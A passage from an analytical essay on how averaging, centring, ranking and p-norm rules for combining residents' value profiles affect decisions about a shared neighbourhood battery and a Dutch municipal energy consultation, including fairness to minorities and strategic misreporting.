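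The most cited reasons for each option are surprising given the mean matrix. Leadership, self-determination, and nature and landscape are each the most cited reason for one of the three most popular options. Cost-effectiveness is the most cited reason only for the market, storage and becoming a major supplier, which are the three least popular options.

One can also combine the two published averages directly, by multiplying each entry in the mean matrix by the mean points for its option and adding up each row. This puts leadership first by a wide margin:

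| | Mentions | Share of mentions on its main option | Mean rank | Mean matrix × mean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 509 | 20% | 2.14 | 10.8 |
| Nature and landscape | 433 | 62% | 2.53 | 8.9 |
| Leadership | 458 | 76% | 2.90 | 15.3 |
| Cooperation | 307 | 43% | 2.90 | 8.3 |
| Self-determination | 391 | 78% | 2.91 | 10.7 |

The difference comes from the starting matrix, which uses a threshold of 20 motivations. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for all six options, so it starts with all of a participant's points. Leadership has a 1 for only three options, which together received 60 points on average. The matrix gives leadership the same credit for the market option, with 42 motivations, as for municipal control, with 349. The later corrections can take points away from cost-effectiveness only for options where the participant named one of the other values as a reason, so it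 keeps any points given without naming any of the five values.

A different threshold would give a different winner. If a link needed 100 motivations, cost-effectiveness would be linked only to the market option, and leadership only to municipal control. Before any corrections, the average participant's points would then rank leadership first with 29 points and cost-effectiveness last with 9. This problem arises before averaging, and averaging does not remove it. Errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel out in a mean, but a starting assumption applied to all 795 people remains.

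One could still defend the published order, because people who disagree about who should run the energy transition may all want money well spent, and a concern that comes up under every option could well be the most widely shared. But cost-effectiveness, the value ranked first, is of little help in choosing between the options, because it has the least influence on the choice per unit of weight. In the starting matrix, its row contains only ones, so any weight on it raises all six scores by the same amount. In the mean matrix, its entries differ by at most 0.059, compared with 0.448 for leadership.

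### One person's 5 and another's

The mean of zeros and ones is the share of people with a one. A mean of ratings is harder to interpret because averaging assumes that equal ratings represent equal concern. If Anna and Ben both rate security at 5 out of 6, nothing in a questionnaire establishes that they are equally concerned about it.

Economists know this as the problem of interpersonal comparability and have mostly discussed it in terms of utility, a measure of how well off people are or how strongly they prefer something. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), argued that no observation can show that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. A person's choices show only how she ranks things, and people can introspect only on their own minds. In a 1938 article, he retold the story of a Brahmin who claimed to be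 ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the man but thought he could not prove him wrong. He was willing to count people as equals but regarded this as an ethical assumption, not a finding.

John Harsanyi was more optimistic. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he pointed out that people compare each other's satisfactions all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Such judgements can be wrong, but he thought they were about facts. He also proved a theorem that is often cited in favour of adding utilities. If each individual's preferences and society's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted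 sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how many units of Ben's utility equal one of Anna's. It also applies to utilities of outcomes, and an entry in a value matrix is only one of the things that determine those.

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) sets out a range of cases between no comparability and full comparability, and comparable units are enough for ranking options by their total. Suppose Anna rates the 20 per cent reserve at 2 out of 10 and the 60 per cent reserve at 8, while Ben rates them at 8 and 4. The means are 5 and 6, so the larger reserve wins. If Ben is a generous rater and his ratings should both be one point lower, both means fall by half a point and the larger reserve still wins. But if he avoids the ends of the scale, and his 8 and 4 express what Anna would call 10 and 2, the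 means become 6 and 5 and the smaller reserve wins.

Sen also showed that rough comparisons can be enough. In his example, Nero plays his fiddle while Rome burns. We can conclude that the fire lowered total welfare without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against the Romans' misery, because no plausible weighting would reverse the result.

The same test works for a battery. Anna prefers the larger reserve by 6 points and Ben prefers the smaller by 4, so the mean favors the larger. That result holds unless one of Ben's points is worth at least one and a half of Anna's, which is quite possible, so the mean is weak grounds for choosing the larger reserve. If 25 households prefer the larger reserve by 3 points each and five prefer the smaller by 3, the minority's points would have to be worth at least five times as much to change the result. An operator cannot measure that ratio but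 can ask whether anything about the five households makes it plausible, such as medical equipment or serious debt.

A mean describes how a group answered, which is useful even to someone who fully agrees with Robbins. If the same residents give security an average rating of 4.9 one year and 4.1 the next, their answers have changed, and so has their concern for security, unless they have started to use the scale differently. This inference assumes only that each person's ratings are comparable with her own from a year earlier.

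Many surveys avoid open-ended ratings by giving everyone a fixed total to divide. In a PVE, each participant has 100 points and their value weights add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by writing higher numbers. A fixed total applies Robbins's ethical assumption without testing it. For example, a resident who uses a breathing machine at night gets the same 100 points as a neighbour who would sleep through a power cut.

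### Subtracting each person's own average

Psychologists who measure values have a standard correction for people who tend to give high or low ratings throughout. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, another of Schwartz's instruments, describes people who hold certain values and asks respondents how similar each one is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) explains that Schwartz recommends subtracting a person's mean rating from each of their value scores, so that the results reflect the relative importance of each value rather than the person's tendency to rate high or low. *AI and My Values* (2026) applies this person-centred scoring to a 57-item version, subtracting the person's mean across all 57 items from their mean for each value.

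Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, published both kinds of score for 121 people in the United States and Britain who filled in the 21-item version. The spread in this selection of their figures is the standard deviation:

| | Raw mean | Centred mean | Raw spread | Centred spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.14 | +0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Security | 4.89 | +0.46 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
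| Self-direction | 4.86 | +0.42 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | −0.12 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Stimulation | 3.59 | −0.85 | 1.37 | 1.08 |

The centred score of +0.42 for self-direction shows that its raw score of 4.86, which looks high, is less than half a point above these people's usual rating. Centring also shrinks the spreads, so part of the disagreement in the raw scores came from some people giving higher ratings overall than others. It does not change the order of the values, because it lowers all ten means by the same amount, about 4.44. This always happens when everyone answers every question, because centring then subtracts the average of everybody's personal means from the raw mean of each value.

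Two invented residents show what does change. Femke gives high ratings and Joris gives low ones:

| | Cost | Security | Environment | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femke, raw | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Joris, raw | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, raw | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Femke, centred | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Joris, centred | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, centred | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Centring lowers every average by 3.5, so cost stays first, but it reverses the comparison between the two residents. Femke's raw score for cost is higher than Joris's, 5 to 3, while his is higher after centring. This matters to anyone who sorts residents into groups or compares one street with another.

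Centring can also change the order if people skip questions. Suppose Femke leaves cost blank. The raw average for cost is then Joris's 3, which ties with the environment for last place, behind security at 3.5. Cost drops only because the one person who rated it is a strict rater. With centring, Femke's mean is still 5, and the averages are +1 for cost, 0 for security and −0.5 for the environment, so cost stays first. This is a good reason to centre when a consultation has many missing answers.

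Centring leaves the problem that Sen identified unsolved, because differences in people's units can still change which option has the highest total. It removes only differences in level, which cannot affect that result. Dividing each person's centred scores by their spread would put everyone on the same scale, but only by assuming that all people hold their priorities equally strongly.

Park and colleagues found some evidence against that assumption. They gave participants a choice of AI advisors and measured how far apart each person's competing values were. The third of participants with the largest gaps refused to let any advisor draft a message in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the smallest gaps. The analysis was exploratory, and people who give extreme ratings may also refuse more readily. But the gaps seem to carry some information about the person,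 and dividing by the spread would discard it.

Centred scores also cannot be used directly as weights in an objective, because those weights must not be negative. A negative score means only that a person rated a value below their own average. Somebody who rates the environment at 5 out of 6 and everything else at 6 has a negative score for the environment. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, collected such profiles from 959 Americans and used 152 of them, chosen to differ as much as possible, to tailor a language model's advice. Their prompt lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as low priorities. An energy-management system that followed the same rule could neglect the environment on behalf of someone who rated it at 5 out of 6.

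A person's centred scores are relative to their own average, so one score can fall simply because others rise. For this reason, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which examines whether conversations with language models shift people's priorities, also reports uncentred means. The choice of average makes a small difference too. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) subtracts the mean of the ten value scores rather than the mean of the 21 items, which would give universalism more weight because it has three items and the other values have two. Park and colleagues describe subtracting the item mean, but their ten centred means add up to zero, which fits the mean of the value scores. With the item mean, self-direction would be about +0.39.

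### Equal steps between ranks

Rankings avoid differences in how people use a rating scale, since everyone's top value gets a 1. But averaging ranks treats all steps between them as equal. Moving a value from second to first place for one person changes the mean as much as moving it from fifth to fourth for another, even if the first change reflects a deep conviction and the second an arbitrary choice between two values the person hardly cares about.

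Suppose Sietske weights security at 0.80, cost at 0.11 and the environment at 0.09, while Wim weights cost at 0.36, the environment at 0.34 and security at 0.30. Averaging their weights puts security far ahead, at 0.55 against 0.235 for cost. Averaging their ranks puts cost first, with an average rank of 1.5 against 2 for security, because Wim's third place for security counts as much as Sietske's first place, even though he weights the three values almost equally.

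Averaging ranks also requires a convention for ties, and Lera-Leri and colleagues give tied values the same position. Without ties, the five mean ranks would add up to 15. They add up to 13.38, so tied values evidently share the better position, and a participant who ranks two values equally at the top counts as putting both first. Giving each of those values a rank of 1.5 would be just as reasonable and would keep every participant's total at 15.

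The assumption of equal steps causes the most trouble when someone converts the mean ranks into value weights. A simple method subtracts each mean rank from 6 and scales the results to add up to 1. This gives cost-effectiveness a weight of 0.23, nature and landscape 0.21, and the other three values 0.19 each. Decision analysts often instead use rank-order centroid weights, which are the average of all sets of weights that fit a ranking. With the three tied values sharing third to fifth place, this method gives cost-effectiveness 0.46, nature and landscape 0.26, and the others 0.10 each.

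The two methods choose different options when applied to the mean matrix. With the nearly equal weights, municipal leadership scores highest, at 0.154, and large-scale generation scores 0.110. With the centroid weights, large-scale generation wins by 0.148 to 0.128, although participants gave it only about half as many points as municipal leadership. The calculations differ only in how much more first place is worth than third, which no participant was asked about. A scheme that will use a weighted objective should therefore ask participants for weights from the start.

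### The case for the mean

Still, the mean has advantages for a community that has to agree on a method. A resident who has never heard of least squares can understand that 45.2 per cent of participants linked leadership to municipal control, and anyone with the data can check the figure on a spreadsheet. Operators also need to keep only the totals. When a new household joins, they add its numbers and divide again, and they can combine the means of two streets without looking at any individual matrix.

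The mean also has the advantage of responding to every household's rating. If one of thirty households raises its rating of security by 0.3, the collective entry rises by 0.01, wherever that household stands relative to the others. People can therefore gain influence by exaggerating, but on a scale from 0 to 1 no household can move an entry by more than one thirtieth. The published Dutch averages respond to individual changes only in part. If someone becomes slightly more convinced that leadership matters, their matrix of zeros and ones or their ranking stays the same until the change is large enough to flip an entry or swap two places.

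Averaging counts each person equally, provided that the community has agreed to use people as the units. In a second case study, Lera-Leri and colleagues averaged the preferences of 34 European countries between religiosity and permissiveness. When every country counted the same, religiosity led by 0.535 to 0.465. When countries were weighted by population, permissiveness led by 0.505 to 0.495. The thirty homes face the same choice, since a household of five could count the same as a person living alone or five times as much.

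Finally, if residents differ only in their value weights, the mean profile gives each option the average of the residents' own scores. Anna and Ben, for example, have the same matrix but different weights. She scores the 60 per cent reserve at 0.72 and he scores it at 0.52, and their mean profile gives it the average, 0.62. The same holds if residents share their weights and differ only in their matrices. For anyone who accepts that the residents' scores are comparable, this is a good argument for averaging, because the system then picks the option with the highest average score.

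The equality no longer holds when residents differ in both their weights and their ratings. Suppose Anna gives security a weight of 0.6 and rates the small reserve at 0.3 for it, while another resident gives security 0.2 and rates the reserve at 0.9. Security adds 0.18 to the small reserve's score for each of them. The mean profile multiplies an average weight of 0.4 by an average rating of 0.6 and gets 0.24. Security adds more to the score in the mean profile than it does for either resident because Anna, who worries more about power cuts, also expects the small reserve to cope worse with them.

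## Whether the mean profile represents anyone

In that last example, the mean profile gives security more influence over the score than either resident does. Whether this makes it unrepresentative depends on what "representative" means. A profile may represent people because somebody holds it, because most of them are close to it, or because they get their fair share of decisions under it. A profile can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

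### Whether anybody holds it

No participant in the Dutch data holds the mean profile. Every participant's matrix contains only zeros and ones, while all 30 entries of the mean matrix are fractions. For example, the mean entry linking leadership to municipal control is 0.452, but each participant could only make that link or not. The mean ranks have the same problem, since nature and landscape has a mean rank of 2.53, which no participant gave it.

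Every entry in the mean matrix is below one half, so rounding it to the nearest matrix that a participant could hold gives all zeros, which means that no value is relevant to any option. A participant may well have ranked the values in the same order as the mean profile, with cost-effectiveness first, nature and landscape second and the other three tied, although the published results do not give the number who did. On Anna's scale, which allows every number from 0 to 1, a resident could match the mean exactly, but this would be very unlikely with six entries and three weights to match.

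I doubt that this matters much by itself.

A mean profile can be useful even if it matches nobody, just as an average of 2.1 people per household is useful for planning a heating network. One practical advantage of using a real person's profile instead is that the operator can ask that person what the software should do in a case the survey did not cover.

### How far people are from the mean

Lera-Leri and colleagues' mean matrix contains enough information to work out how close people are to it, although they do not publish the figure. Take one entry with mean m. A share m of the participants have a 1 there, so they are 1 − m away, and the rest have a 0 and are m away. The average squared distance for that entry is therefore:

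m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m² = m(1 − m)

The 30 entries sum to 2.78 and their squares sum to 0.63, so the average squared distance from a participant to the mean is 2.15.

An all-zero matrix provides a baseline for that number. A participant's squared distance from it is the number of ones in their own matrix, which averages 2.78. By this measure, the mean profile, built from the answers of 795 people, is only 23 per cent closer to them than a table of zeros, which requires no data. Three entries account for about three quarters of the improvement: leadership under municipal control, self-determination under residents' own initiative, and nature and landscape under large-scale generation. Without squaring, the mean profile does worse than the zeros, with an average distance of 4.29 against 2.78.

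The squared distance between two randomly chosen participants' matrices averages 4.29, twice the average squared distance between a participant's matrix and the mean. This ratio is the same in every population, however divided, so it is not evidence that the mean represents this one well.

Each link a participant makes also increases their distance from the mean, because every entry in the mean is below one half. A participant with no links, if there was one, would have a squared distance of 0.63, compared with 1.24 for somebody who made the three most common links and 5.27 for somebody who gave cost-effectiveness as a reason for all six options, even though cost-effectiveness has the best mean rank. Since the matrix apparently records a link that a participant didn't mention as a 0, the distances partly measure how much participants wrote and are weak evidence of how much they disagree.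 The same calculation would be more informative for a battery scheme whose residents had all rated every entry.

### The average airman

Even with complete measurements, few people are close to the mean on everything at once. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, demonstrated this with body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually included the middle 25 to 30 per cent of the men. For height, the range was roughly 174 to 178 centimetres.

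Daniels then applied the measurements one after another. Height left 1,055 men, and chest circumference left 302 of them. The remaining steps left 143, 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally none. Daniels chose measurements used in designing clothes, though people often tell this as a story about cockpits. He added that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result.

The zero is not very surprising. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, the shares in Daniels's table imply that only about one man in 350,000 would have passed all ten. The actual odds are better because body measurements are correlated, as values presumably are to some extent. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band and found that three of 6,068 US military personnel passed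 all ten, and none of 2,391 civilians did.

A mean profile won't necessarily fit residents as badly as an average uniform, even though a value matrix with 30 entries has three times as many dimensions as Daniels's test. A jacket has to fit at the chest, neck and sleeve separately, whereas errors in a weighted score can cancel out. If the profile overstates both Anna's concern about cost and how well the larger reserve serves cost, it may still choose the reserve she wants. If she is far from the mean on many entries, that is a reason to check the profile's decisions, because whether she has lost anything depends on them.

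### Two camps with the same mean

All three people who passed in the military sample were men, although about a third of the sample were women. No women remained after the sixth measurement. When a population has two groups with different averages, the overall mean falls between them and is usually further from the smaller group's average.

In a divided population, the mean can be far from every household's own weight. Suppose fifteen of the thirty homes give security a weight of 0.9 and the other fifteen give it 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and every household is 0.4 away from it. On another street, all thirty weights lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and the mean is also 0.5. An operator can't tell these streets apart from the mean alone, but can do so with the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0.16 on the first street and at most 0.0025 on the second. In practice, weights also vary within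 each camp. If two camps are equally large and their weights follow bell curves of the same width, the combined distribution dips in the middle once the camps' averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

The published Dutch averages do not show whether the participants split into camps. The 45.2 per cent who linked leadership to municipal control and the 39.6 per cent who linked self-determination to residents' own initiative could be entirely different people, or the larger group could include everyone in the smaller one. Both cases would produce the same mean matrix, so the individual matrices are needed to tell them apart.

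Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) write in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that where people cluster around different positions, a single consensus "might not be representative of any individual", and they recommend computing several. They also suggest investigating any large distance between a person's estimated values and the collective ones before accepting it. In their example, Amber, a participant in a consultation on COVID-19 rules, has estimated values that differ noticeably from the collective ones. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or the software may have misread her behaviour, so a software agent asks her about specific choices. Her answers may reveal that she holds an unusual view or that the distance was a measurement error.

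### A fair share of the decisions

Residents will notice how often the system decides against them, but most will never see how far their own values are from the profile. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects whose preferences decide outcomes and found that it gives minorities less than their share of decisions.

The method they tested comes from research on self-driving cars. The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices to estimate a set of weights for each of 1.3 million people. They then averaged the weights across people for use in the car's objective.

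Feffer and colleagues simplified the population to a majority and a minority, and assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. Identical weights point the same way, and completely opposed weights are 180 degrees apart. They also assumed that the alternatives vary evenly in all directions. The contested cases, meaning the pairs of alternatives on which the groups disagree, then make up a third of all pairs when the arrows are 60 degrees apart and two thirds at 120 degrees.

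Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the arrows, which all have the same length. The averaged arrow lies at an angle β from the majority's, where:

tan β = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a share β/φ of the contested cases, because every degree that the collective arrow turns away from the majority's flips the same number of them. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

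| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases contested | Turn towards the minority | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

When the two groups' profiles are 60 degrees apart, the minority wins nearly its full 30 per cent of contested cases. At 170 degrees, the groups disagree about almost everything and the minority wins one contested case in 23. Averaging the profiles is like adding two arrows. When they point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it, so the average still points close to where the majority wanted. The minority turns the average most at about 115 degrees, and beyond that, stronger disagreement turns it less.

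### What this means for a shared battery

This field usually defines value weights as never negative. Two residents' arrows can then be at most 90 degrees apart, so the bottom rows of the table do not apply, and in the model a 30 per cent minority wins at least 26 per cent. Larger angles can occur when the weights are for features that some people like and others dislike, such as the number of turbines near a village.

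The assumption that all arrows are equally long matters too. If everyone's weights add up to 1, people who divide their weight less evenly have longer arrows and pull the mean further. For example, if a 70 per cent majority weights two values equally and the minority cares only about the first, the minority wins 37 per cent of the contested cases, more than its 30 per cent share. If the two groups swap priorities, the minority wins 22 per cent.

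The model's other assumption, that decisions vary evenly in all directions, is harder to defend for a battery. A mean profile can share decisions fairly only if they differ enough for different people to win them. Suppose 21 of the thirty households have Ben's weights and nine have Anna's. Their arrows are about 50 degrees apart, so in the model Anna's group would win 29 per cent of the contested cases. But the software's choice is between a reserve of 20 per cent and one of 60 per cent. With the mean weights of 0.48 for cost, 0.32 for security and 0.20 for the environment, the smaller reserve scores 0.65 and the larger 0.58. If the software faces this choice every evening, it picks the smaller reserve every time, and Anna's group never wins.

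### When people adjust their answers

So far everyone has answered honestly, but Ben's group could do better by exaggerating the weight it gives to cost. If its 21 households report 0.77 for cost, 0.03 for security and 0.20 for the environment, and Anna's nine answer honestly, the mean becomes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which are Ben's true weights.

Feffer and colleagues prove that in their model, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that aligns the average with the majority's true direction. The minority can exaggerate in return, so the researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of reports in which neither group could do better by changing its own. Whenever an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every contested case. A minority of 30 per cent then wins none of these cases, though it would have won 28 per cent of them with honest answers.

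For a minority of this size, an equilibrium exists if the groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. In it, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority reports an arrow 25 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. At wider angles, no pair of fixed reports is stable, because at least one group always has a reason to change its answer. This starts at a smaller angle when the groups are closer in size.

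Feffer and colleagues also argue, informally, that group members would not need to coordinate if they knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. People in a single consultation of 1,376 would probably not know either, and in Súdwest-Fryslân the participants would also have had to guess how annotators would read their reasons. Residents are much more likely to know both on a street of thirty homes that votes every year and publishes the result. A scale with fixed ends gives the minority some protection there. If Anna's nine households all put their whole weight on security, the mean weight on security is at least 0.3, and Ben's group could bring it down to 0.2 only with negative weights.

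People can use the same tactic against other rules. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines a method that maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off. In its two-person example, both people get a satisfaction of 0.5 if they answer honestly. One of them can get 0.75 by misreporting, which leaves the other with 0.375.

### Rules that guarantee a share

Researchers have since looked for rules that give minorities a guaranteed share. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on long series of decisions, using Moral Machine data with one preference model per country. For comparison, it also trained a single model on everybody's answers combined. That model performed much like ordinary approval voting, in which the alternative with the most approvals wins, which suggests a bias towards majority opinions.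 The same bias could arise if an operator skipped the averaging step and trained software on all residents' choices together.

Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, proposes a rule that combines many rankings into one that agrees with each of them at least in proportion to how many people hold it. For example, a ranking held by 30 per cent of people will match the collective ranking on at least 30 per cent of pairwise comparisons. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because pairs on which everyone agrees count towards the 30 per cent.

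*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) re-examines Feffer and colleagues' two groups, counting only contested pairs. As the groups approach complete opposition, the minority's share falls towards zero under the ordinary mean and two common alternatives. The paper proposes replacing the ordinary mean with an "angular mean", which gives both groups at least their proportional share in expectation at every angle. When a 30 per cent minority's arrow points 170 degrees away from the majority's, a proportional result requires turning the collective arrow 51 degrees from the majority's, but the ordinary mean turns it only seven.

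A much simpler way to get proportional shares is to draw one resident at random and use that person's profile. In Feffer and colleagues' model, this gives the minority its exact share in expectation, and nobody gains by lying, because anyone's answers might be the ones used. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) characterises the rules under which nobody gains by misreporting when preferences are linear, and its main example is also the random draw.

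A randomly drawn profile represents people in two of the three senses, since somebody holds it and everyone has a proportional chance of getting their way, but it may be far from most people's values. In the Dutch data, a randomly drawn matrix would have an average squared distance of 4.29 from the participants, twice that of the mean. Economists have objected that the method leaves too much to chance. For a battery, the strength of this objection depends on how often the draw takes place. A new draw every day would give Anna's nine households their reserve on about 30 per cent of days, whereas a single draw for the life of the battery would probably leave them without it.

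### Compromises that resemble nobody

A defender of the mean can reply that a compromise need not match any one person's values. A coalition agreement can be fair even if it matches no party's manifesto. On this view, it does not matter that nobody holds the mean profile or that most residents' values are some distance from it, as long as residents do reasonably well under it.

The reply is right about many energy decisions. Suppose Anna cares mostly about the reserve and Ben mostly about who loses power first when the cable is full. A profile that follows her view on the reserve and his on curtailment gives each of them the decision that matters more to them, although neither would have written that profile. Feffer and colleagues' figures also support the reply when groups differ moderately, answer honestly and face varied decisions. A minority of 30 per cent that wins 28 per cent of the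 contested cases has little to complain about, because its share of wins nearly matches its size.

It is much weaker for a single repeated decision, because averaging people's weights does not necessarily produce a compromise between the outcomes they want. The midpoint between Anna's and Ben's weights selects the 60 per cent reserve, which is what Anna wanted. A 40 per cent reserve would be halfway between their choices, but a weighted sum can fail to select a middle option whatever the weights are.

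Even a middle outcome is fair only if it is worth something to both sides. A 40 per cent reserve would supply the thirty homes for six hours and forty minutes. Most of Anna's group would be better off than with the smaller reserve, which lasts three hours and twenty minutes. But a neighbour who needs his breathing machine for eight hours may be no better off, and Ben would still lose income.

Coalition parties also negotiate their agreement and can refuse to sign it. Survey participants can do neither, because the average is computed after they have answered. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better formulas will not be enough and that people need ways to debate and reconcile their values. An operator could start by running the mean profile on the previous winter's data and showing each household which contested decisions it would have won and lost. Residents could then judge the compromise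 by its results before agreeing to it.

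## How the choice of rule changes the profile

Suppose ten households tell an operator how much weight the software should give to backup reserve, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to low cost. Seven answer 0.2, two answer 0.5 and one answers 1.0. The median is 0.2, the mean is 0.34 and the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers is 0.6. All three are defensible summaries of the ten answers, but the midpoint is three times the median.

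All three come from one family of aggregation rules, which Lera-Leri and colleagues took from research on social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones. A rule in this family picks the number c that minimises:

(w₁ · |x₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂ · |x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ · |xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁ is the first household's answer, and every household's weight w is 1, as in an ordinary average. The operator chooses p, which is at least 1. The result c is the median when p is 1 and the mean when p is 2. As p grows towards infinity, the largest distance outweighs all the others and c approaches the midpoint.

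The rule acts as if each household pulled c towards its own answer with a force equal to its distance from c raised to the power p − 1, and it puts c where the pulls from above and below balance. With p = 1, every household pulls equally hard at any distance, so only the number of households on each side matters. Moving c up from 0.2 would bring it closer to three households and further from seven. With p = 2, the pull grows with distance, and at the mean the household at 1.0 pulls almost five times as hard as each of the seven.

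| p | Weight on reserve | Average distance to a household | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| infinity (midpoint) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

If all ten households share Anna's ratings for cost and security, the 60 per cent reserve scores higher than the 20 per cent reserve once the weight on security passes 0.45. The first three rules in the table therefore lead to the 20 per cent reserve, and the last two lead to the 60 per cent reserve. The switch happens at a p of about 3.5.

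### Finding the profile for any p

For a matrix or a ranking, the formula sums the distances over all entries. Lera-Leri and colleagues use linear programming, a routine optimisation method, for p = 1 and p = infinity, and take the mean for p = 2.

For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares. A distance to the power p is the squared distance multiplied by the distance to the power p − 2, so the software can take a weighted mean, calculate new weights from the distances, and repeat. The simplest version can fail to converge. For the ten households and p = 3, it starts at 0.34, moves to 0.52 and then returns to 0.34, while the answer is 0.42. They therefore chose a version that is guaranteed to converge for every p. A scheme with thirty homes could do without that version, because for any finite p a program can solve for each entry separately, repeatedly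 halving an interval to find the balance point.

### Zeros, halves and a five-way tie

The median of the 795 matrices from Súdwest-Fryslân is a matrix of zeros, because the median of zeros and ones is the majority value and no link had a majority. If 39 more people had linked leadership to municipal control, that entry would have changed from 0 to 1.

The midpoint rule gives 0.5 in all 30 entries, because at least one participant made each link and at least one did not. The number of people on each side has no effect. About 359 participants linked leadership to municipal control and about three linked it to becoming a major energy supplier, yet both entries are 0.5.

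Between these extremes, the entry for a link that a share m of participants made satisfies:

c ÷ (1 − c) = (m ÷ (1 − m))^(1/(p − 1))

| Link | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, municipality leads | 0 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Cost-effectiveness, market decides | 0 | 0.134 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Leadership, major supplier | 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

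As p rises, rare links become closer in strength to common ones. At p = 10, a link that three people made is about 70 per cent as strong as one that 359 people made.

Neither extreme would be useful in a weighted objective. A matrix of zeros gives every policy a score of 0, and a matrix of 0.5s gives every policy a score of 0.5 if the weights add up to 1. In both cases all six policies tie, so the municipality's energy policy would depend on how the software breaks ties.

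The value rankings also change with p (positions within 0.05 of each other again count as tied):

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

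With p = 1, which uses the median rank, cost-effectiveness ties for first with nature and landscape. The median of 795 whole-number ranks is a whole number, so two values can easily tie even if participants ranked one of them better on average. The mean reflects that difference, and cost-effectiveness comes clearly first. With p = infinity, all five values tie at 3, the midpoint between first and fifth place, which happens if each value came first for at least one participant and last for another.

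The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest answers, and among 795 people there is nearly always someone at each end of a five-point scale. A designer could therefore have predicted the five-way tie in Súdwest-Fryslân before the consultation began. The midpoint is more informative for ten households, or for a scale whose ends people rarely use.

### The European reversal

Changing the rule does not reorder the values in the Dutch rankings. The published example of a reversal is Lera-Leri and colleagues' European case, which compares religiosity with permissiveness. They took the share of a country's citizens who consider religion important as the country's preference for religiosity and the remaining share as its preference for permissiveness, so a collective figure above 0.5 puts religiosity first.

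They also estimated how each value bears on two matters, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. For permissiveness, they used the opinions of people who do not consider religion important. The last column shows the collective judgement of parenthood by homosexual couples in the light of permissiveness:

| p | Religiosity, countries count equally | Religiosity, weighted by population | Parenthood, weighted by population |
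|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 |

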